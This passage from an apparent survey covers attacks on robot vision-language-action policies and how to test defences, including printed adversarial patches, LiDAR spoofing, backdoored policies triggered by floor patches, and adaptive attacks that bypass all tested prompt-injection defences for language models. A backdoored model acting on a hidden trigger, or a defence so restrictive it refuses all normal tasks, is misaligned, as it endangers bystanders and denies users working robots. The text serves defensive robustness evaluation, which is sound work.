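Here d measures the difference between two actions, Q_ij is a high estimate of how much the second mask changes the action in clean images, and τ is a tolerance. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so the attacker can't influence the action chosen with that mask. The robot carries out A_i, which passed the test of being close to that action.

This guarantee covers the action but does not ensure that the task succeeds. If the mask that covers the patch also covers the cup, the model may choose a wrong action without any influence from the attacker. Lu and colleagues' proof that the task succeeds also assumes that actions this close to the attack-free ones always complete it, which is hard to check in advance. They set the tolerance τ so that at least half of clean runs should pass every check. A larger τ would pass more clean runs but weaken the guarantee,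 because the accepted action could differ more from the attack-free one.

The limit on patch size is a more practical problem. Masks with sides of M pixels, placed s pixels apart, cover every patch up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. Lu and colleagues use 75-pixel masks to certify patches of up to 38 by 38 pixels, about 3% of an image 224 pixels wide. The limited-view patch is 42 pixels wide in such an image, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. An attacker can also print a larger patch, and any patch fills more of the image as the camera gets closer to it.

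This defence takes a lot of computing because every check needs a separate run of the model. With masks 38 pixels apart, a 224-pixel image needs five positions along each side, or 25 masks. If the first mask passes, the software needs 27 runs, including one on the unmasked image. If none passes, it may need up to 651. At a tenth of a second per run, each decision takes between 2.7 seconds and just over a minute. Models that plan several actions at once need fewer decisions, but the robot would still have to wait for each one.

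In simulated patch attacks, π0.5 with the defence completed 91% of its tasks, and in 77% it both succeeded and passed every check. For π0, the figures were 84% and 62%. Lu and colleagues don't give the success rates without the defence in the same table, so these numbers don't show how much of the lost performance the defence recovered.

In the reported tests on a physical arm running π0.5, with ten trials per condition, the arm succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with the patch and the defence. The improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance. Only three of the six successful runs with the defence passed every check. When no mask passes, the software carries out the action that came closest to passing, so in the other three runs the robot took at least one action without any guarantee.

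### Image filters

Filters take much less computation, because they only process the image before it reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both against their limited-view patch. The average attack success rate was 81.0% without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur.

JPEG compression worked far better against DRIFT, probably because that patch depends more on fine detail. A patch that has to work after being printed and photographed must already tolerate some blur, so filters may be least effective against the most practical attacks. An attacker who knows about the filter can also include it when optimising the patch.

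Filters process the whole image the same way, without information about which part is false. The joint-angle check gets that information from a second sensor. CertVLA works without it, but only by trying every mask position.

### When the attacker can alter the trusted sensor

Each check that relies on a trusted sensor fails if the attacker can alter that sensor too. An attacker inside a robot arm's computer could change the joint angles to match a false arm in the image, and the alarm score would stay low. An attacker with a laser can make a robot with a collision monitor drive on by removing all but three LiDAR points from the stop zone, or make it stop by adding four false points.

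A manipulated LiDAR can be harder to detect than a broken one. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware hidden in the sensor that an attacker can activate remotely. Systems that stopped safely when the LiDAR data disappeared still accepted plausible false shapes. A timeout like Nav2's would also miss the attack, because the false data arrive on time. The paper recommends protecting the sensor first, with signed firmware and checks that it is running approved code, and treats comparisons between sensors as secondary.

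An attacker may also fool two sensors into detecting the same nonexistent object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines camera and LiDAR spoofing against vehicles that rely on agreement between the two sensors. Light projected into the scene can make the camera software detect the object, and laser pulses can supply matching LiDAR points. This takes more equipment and coordination than a printed patch, so a consistency check still stops many attackers.

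Sensors can also disagree when none of them is under attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studies mirrors that create false objects in LiDAR data, proposes flagging any object that the LiDAR detects and the camera doesn't. It warns that a simple version of this check could be dangerous in low light, because the camera may miss a real obstacle and the software would then discard the LiDAR's correct detection.

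## How robustness should be measured

Much of the uncertainty about attacks on robots comes from the way researchers test them. Without a control patch, a physical trial can't show how much of the damage came from the pattern, and a success rate reported without a trial count may be largely due to luck. Researchers can avoid these problems in five steps: describing the attacker sensor by sensor, measuring whole runs of the robot, isolating the cause of any failure, repeating the runs often enough, and attacking each defence with full knowledge of how it works.

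### A threat model for each sensor

For each sensor, testers should write down whether the attacker can read it, whether they can alter it and by what physical means, how large the change can be, and when it can happen. The table does this for a TurtleBot3 in an office corridor. The attacker is a visitor who has a printer and some cardboard boxes but can't touch the robot or get into its software.

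| Sensor | Can the visitor read it? | Can the visitor alter it, and how? | By how much? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Roughly, by taking photographs from the robot's height | Yes, with a printed sheet | Any printable colours, over 3.6% of the image for a patch of the size used in training, and more for a larger sheet | While the sheet is in view |
| LiDAR | Roughly, with a tape measure | Yes, with boxes tall enough to reach the scan; nobody appears to have tested a laser on this type | A box 30 cm wide and a metre away shortens one or two of the 36 distances | Until someone moves the box |
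| Wheel odometry | Roughly, by filming the robot | Only by making the wheels slip, for example on a loose mat | Unknown; depends on the floor | While the robot crosses the mat |
| Inertial sensor | Roughly, by filming the robot | Perhaps, with a loudspeaker | Unknown for this model | While the loudspeaker is close |

The policy reads only the first two sensors. The other two matter if different software uses them to estimate the robot's position. Resolving each "unknown" takes a small experiment, and the tester shouldn't count that sensor as untouched until someone has run it.

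The size column determines which simulated attacks are relevant. For example, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly doesn't represent what this visitor could do. Blocking a sensor also counts as altering it, and Li, Zheng and colleagues list jamming alongside spoofing. An attacker can block a camera by pointing a bright torch at it, which requires no optimisation.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests classifying multi-stage attacks by the first trusted part of the system that the attacker compromises. For the floor-patch backdoor, that is the training process, and the printed sheet comes later. A threat model for that attacker therefore needs an extra row for the training code.

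Liu and colleagues catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 2026. For the part of the system that includes localisation and proprioception, they found more defences than direct attacks and no common threat model. Defences that trust joint angles or odometry therefore rely on readings that few researchers have tried to corrupt.

### Whole runs with the control stack on

Some studies still score attacks on separate images. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) evaluates backdoored VLAs on 100 randomly chosen held-out frames. This is a quick way to compare attacks, but it can't show whether a robot recovers from one bad action. Another reason to test whole runs, given by Ma and colleagues, is that the same action can be safe in one physical situation and dangerous in another. A ten-degree steering error may not matter in the middle of a room but could be disastrous beside a staircase.

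The tester should run the control stack with the same settings the robot will use in deployment. The tester should also record both the policy's command and the robot's movement, because the difference between them shows what the stack did.

Every test of a patch needs three conditions: no patch, a random patch, and the attacker's patch. The random patch should have the same size and position as the attacker's. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, with everything else unchanged, their limited-view attack worked better where the model's attention was strongest than at a random place. The tester should also mix the three conditions through the day. Otherwise a low battery or a change in daylight could affect one condition more than the others.

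*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows why an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a clean baseline. Li, Zhao and colleagues put a printed TMA patch in front of a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, a version of π0, and reported an attack success rate of 42.5%, counting every failed run as a success for the attack. Backdoored versions of π0-fast on the same arm completed only 60% of their clean runs. The paper doesn't report a clean success rate for the model that faced the patch, but if that model also failed 40% of the time without it, the patch had almost no effect. The paper acknowledges the general problem and calls for better evaluation methods.

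Success rates also miss delays. The normalised measure in Wang and colleagues (2026) gives a failed run a score of 1. If the robot succeeds under attack, the score is

max(0, T_attack − T_clean) / (T_limit + 1 − T_clean),

where T_attack and T_clean are the numbers of steps the robot takes with and without the attack, and T_limit is the most it may take. Suppose a task takes 100 steps without an attack and 160 with one, and the limit is 220. The score is 60/121, or about 0.50. If the robot finishes on the very last step, the score is 120/121, so the extra 1 in the denominator keeps a late success just below a failure.

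The average score is hard to interpret without the failure rate. In the limited-view attack on the Spatial suite with K = 10, the robot failed in 33.4% of runs and the average score was 67.6%. Together, these figures imply that the successful runs used about half of their spare steps on average, which the failure rate alone would not show.

The measure has three weaknesses. First, it gives a positive score to ordinary variation. If two clean runs take 100 and 120 steps, treating the second as the attacked run gives a score of 0.17 and swapping them gives 0, so the average is 0.08 with no attack. Comparing clean runs with one another shows how large this effect is. Second, the measure is undefined when the clean run fails, so the tester has to decide in advance how to treat those cases. Third, a robot that stops harmlessly and one that hits a person both score 1, so collisions need a separate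 count.

### Separating two explanations of the TurtleBot3 results

Huang and colleagues first blamed the control stack for the failure of fixed triggers and later blamed varying LiDAR readings. An experiment with three two-way choices could separate these explanations:

- The policy receives live LiDAR distances, or one recorded set that stays frozen from the moment the patch comes into view.
- The control stack is on or off.
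- The attacker trained the backdoor with one fixed patch or with varied patches.

This makes eight cells. Each table row covers two, one with fixed training patches and one with varied patches. The entries are the attack success rates, in per cent, that each explanation would predict if it were complete. They start from the rates Huang and colleagues measured for DGBA, which were 43.4% with a fixed patch and 83.5% with varied patches.

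| LiDAR input | Control stack | Fixed patch, if LiDAR variation is the cause | Fixed patch, if the stack is the cause | Fixed patch, if the camera image is the cause | Varied patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | On | 43 | 43 | 43 | 84 |
| Live | Off | 43 | 84 | 43 | 84 |
| Frozen | On | 84 | 43 | 43 | 84 |
| Frozen | Off | 84 | 84 | 43 | 84 |

The camera image column covers a third possibility, that a policy trained on one exact pattern often fails to recognise it in a real image. In that case, neither freezing the LiDAR input nor switching off the stack would help. The cause may be a mixture, which would produce intermediate values.

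All eight cells should use the same list of starting positions. When the LiDAR input is frozen, the camera's view of the patch then varies from run to run while the distance readings stay the same. One frozen set of readings might happen to favor the backdoor, so half of the frozen runs should use a second set.

Driving straight at an obstacle is the best target behaviour for this test, because both the LiDAR readings and the stack could counteract it. The obstacle could be placed more than half a metre ahead of where the robot first sees the patch, and the attack could count as successful if the robot drives straight for half a metre from there.

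With the stack off and the policy's LiDAR input frozen, nothing would stop the robot from hitting the obstacle, so the robot needs a separate safety stop that reads the live LiDAR and cuts power to the motors. This stop should be on in all eight cells and act only after the half-metre, so that it can't affect the result. A foam obstacle would make a late stop harmless.

The experiment also needs several trained policies. It could use six with fixed patches, each with a different pattern, and six with varied patches. This would show whether the original fixed patch was a poor one. According to Huang and colleagues, planting the backdoor takes four to five hours on one graphics card, so 12 policies would take 48 to 60 hours. Each policy would then drive under all four combinations of LiDAR input and stack.

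Running the eight cells in the simulator first would take little effort and would show whether the backdoor with a fixed patch worked well there. If it didn't, the move to a real robot can't be the reason for its failure.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In the TurtleBot3 comparison, the best baseline scored 57.0% and DGBA 83.5%. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄, the standard formula for the number of runs in each cell is

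n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.570 and p₂ = 0.835, the two terms in the bracket are 1.27 and 0.52. The square of their sum is 3.20, and dividing by 0.265² gives about 45.5, so each cell needs 46 runs and all eight need 368. At five minutes per run, including the reset, that is about 31 hours of robot time, not counting runs without a patch or with a random patch.

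Smaller differences are much more expensive. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 runs per policy.

The eight-cell experiment mainly tests whether the gap between fixed and varied patches shrinks when the LiDAR input is frozen. With 368 runs, the chance of detecting a change would be about 88% if a gap of 26.5 points disappeared completely, but only about one in three if the gap halved. A result of "no significant change" would therefore not rule out a partial reduction.

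These figures treat the runs as independent, but runs of the same policy tend to be similar. With six policies per type, eight runs of each policy would give 48 per cell, and the analysis should compare policies as well as runs. When a robot performs several jobs without a reset, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit, because each job starts from the state the previous one left behind. Ten passes over the same patch on one patrol are not independent trials either.

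Every success rate should come with an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, its 95% limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In Wang, Xu and Li's physical trials, the patched arm succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts without the defence and 16 of 20 with it. The 95% confidence intervals, 11% to 47% and 58% to 92%, don't overlap, so the defence clearly helped, but the true success rate with it could be only slightly above half or as high as about 90%. Tests with fewer trials are even less precise. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, warns that ten trials give a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials when comparing policies on a single task.

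Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester runs the robot twice from each starting position, once with the random patch and once with the attacker's patch, and looks at the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose that in 50 pairs, the robot fails only with the attacker's patch 12 times and only with the random patch twice. If the patches were equally harmful, each of those 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs. Without pairing, distinguishing a 50% rate from a 70% rate takes about 93 runs per condition.

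Researchers often stop an experiment when the result looks convincing, which makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. Checking the results five times during an experiment raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests allow for such checks. The one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which could include the normalised delay measure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a difference took 80 success-or-failure trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

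### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a defence against old attacks mainly shows that it stops those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how researchers have repeatedly broken published defences for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks. It then examines 12 defences meant to protect language models from harmful or hidden instructions, and bypasses all of them using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the success rates of these attacks above 90%, and cites another study in which adaptive attacks beat eight defences more than half the time.

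The same weakness in testing applies to robots, although the percentages don't carry over because those defences protect text systems. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that leading defences for image-based reinforcement learning looked strong because the test attacks were weak. Those attacks could only make changes within a fixed numerical limit, and the policies looked robust even when that limit was large.

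An adaptive attack should target the complete defended robot, including its alarm and any image repair, and the attacker should refine it separately for each defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for software agents that browse the web, giving the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. In that benchmark, an attack fails if the defence raises an alarm before the agent takes the harmful action. Robot tests need the same timing rule, because an alarm raised after a collision cannot prevent it.

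Testers should run ordinary attacks as well as adaptive ones, and report the strongest attack in each case. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the ordinary attack did better than the adaptive one in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, because an attack optimised on the undefended model sometimes transferred well while the search against the defended model got stuck.

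A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker searched badly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed the patch defence SAC but not another, PAD. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex model that makes gradients hard to optimise, but an attacker can search without gradients, so this is weak evidence of robustness. Evaluators can check the search by enlarging the patch until it fills most of the image. If the attack still fails, the search is probably broken, because a policy can't steer using an image that is mostly covered.

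A stronger test of the joint-angle check on robot arms would add the two untried cases: a patch that shifts only the cup's apparent position and a sticker on the gripper. The tester should also report how many optimisation steps and restarts each attack used. Testing should include attacks that people improvise in an hour with tape and boxes, since people have stopped robotaxis with a traffic cone without using an optimiser.

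Defended robots also need to be tested without an attack, to check that they can still do their normal tasks. In *AttackVLA*, adding a protective sentence to the instruction cut a backdoor's success rate from an average of 75% to 0%, but it also cut success on normal tasks to 0%.

Averages over many defences can hide this kind of variation. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences on their own, recommends plotting the result for every defence. If a summary is unavoidable, it suggests reporting the average accuracy under attack and the number of defences that lose more than half of their normal accuracy.

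The proof for a certified defence such as Lu and colleagues' CertVLA already covers adaptive patches, so the tester should check the proof's assumptions instead. For example, the tester could measure how large a printed patch becomes in the image as the camera approaches it.

### The case for worst-case simulation

Physical trials are too slow to cover every test condition. Cui and colleagues' LIBERO-RIG has 210 conditions with 500 runs each, or 105,000 runs per model. At two minutes per run, a physical arm would take 3,500 hours to test one model. A simulator can also restart from exactly the same state, which makes it easy to pair runs, and simulated falls can't injure anyone.

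Testing a policy against a simulated attacker with unrealistic powers can be useful. Suppose the attacker can choose any colours for a square in the image and change them in every frame. A printed square of the same apparent size is the special case in which the pattern stays the same, so a policy that withstands the stronger attacker should also withstand the printed square in the same simulated scenes.

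This argument depends on two conditions. First, the simulated attacker must be able to do everything the physical attacker can. An attacker limited to small changes to each pixel can't reproduce a patch, and the simulated light projection that barely affected π0 evidently left out something that mattered on the real arm. Second, the search must find the worst case or come close to it. An optimiser's failure to find a successful attack doesn't prove that the policy is safe, although failure across several different searches with many restarts is better evidence than a single failed search.

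A successful attack in such a simulation shows only that the policy has a weakness. It takes a physical test to show whether a person with a printer could exploit it. A sensible approach is to search widely in simulation, then test the most damaging printable attacks on the robot, along with a few that appeared harmless in simulation. Testing the seemingly harmless ones would catch errors like the one with projected light.

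### What current benchmarks cover

*AttackVLA* is the closest of the recent benchmarks to this procedure. It runs nine attacks in LIBERO and repeats three of them on the physical Franka arm, in 200 trials altogether. Li, Zhao and colleagues write that success rates were lower on the arm than in simulation. For π0-fast, this is clearly true only of TabVLA, which makes the gripper open. Its success rate fell from about 94% in simulation to 20% on the arm, while the rate for their own backdoor went from 48% to 50% and the rate for the TMA patch from 25% to 42.5%. The tasks differed between the two settings, and the TMA result may be explained by failures that occurred on the arm even without an attack.

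Two other benchmarks, LIBERO-RIG and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), measure robustness without an attacker. *LIBERO-MOR* applies 22 disturbances at three strengths to the same tasks and random seeds. It also tests proprioception separately from vision, which a study of untouched sensors needs to do.

| Benchmark | Threat model by sensor | Closed loop | Isolates causes | Repetition | Adaptive attacks on defences |
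|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttackVLA* | No; lists the development stages each attack involves | Yes, simulated and physical, but without a random patch | Partly; compares image and text triggers | 200 physical trials over several conditions, without intervals | No; tests defences against an unchanged backdoor |
| LIBERO-RIG | No attacker | Yes, simulated | Yes, one hardware change at a time | 500 runs per condition, with significance tests | No |
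| *LIBERO-MOR* | No attacker, but separates vision from proprioception | Yes, simulated | Yes, by type and strength of disturbance | Same tasks and seeds for every disturbance | No |

*RoboJailBench* (2026) covers attacks that try to make a robot accept harmful requests. It draws its 18 risk categories from formal standards and records of real incidents, and it scores usefulness alongside security, so a defence can't do well by refusing everything. The categories could help a tester decide what an attacker might want, but they don't describe how an attacker could alter a camera or a LiDAR.

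NIST's 2025 taxonomy supplies common terms for an attacker's knowledge and access, which helps with the first step. It does not set a number of trials or a pass mark, so a manufacturer could describe an attack on its robot in NIST's terms after testing that attack only once.
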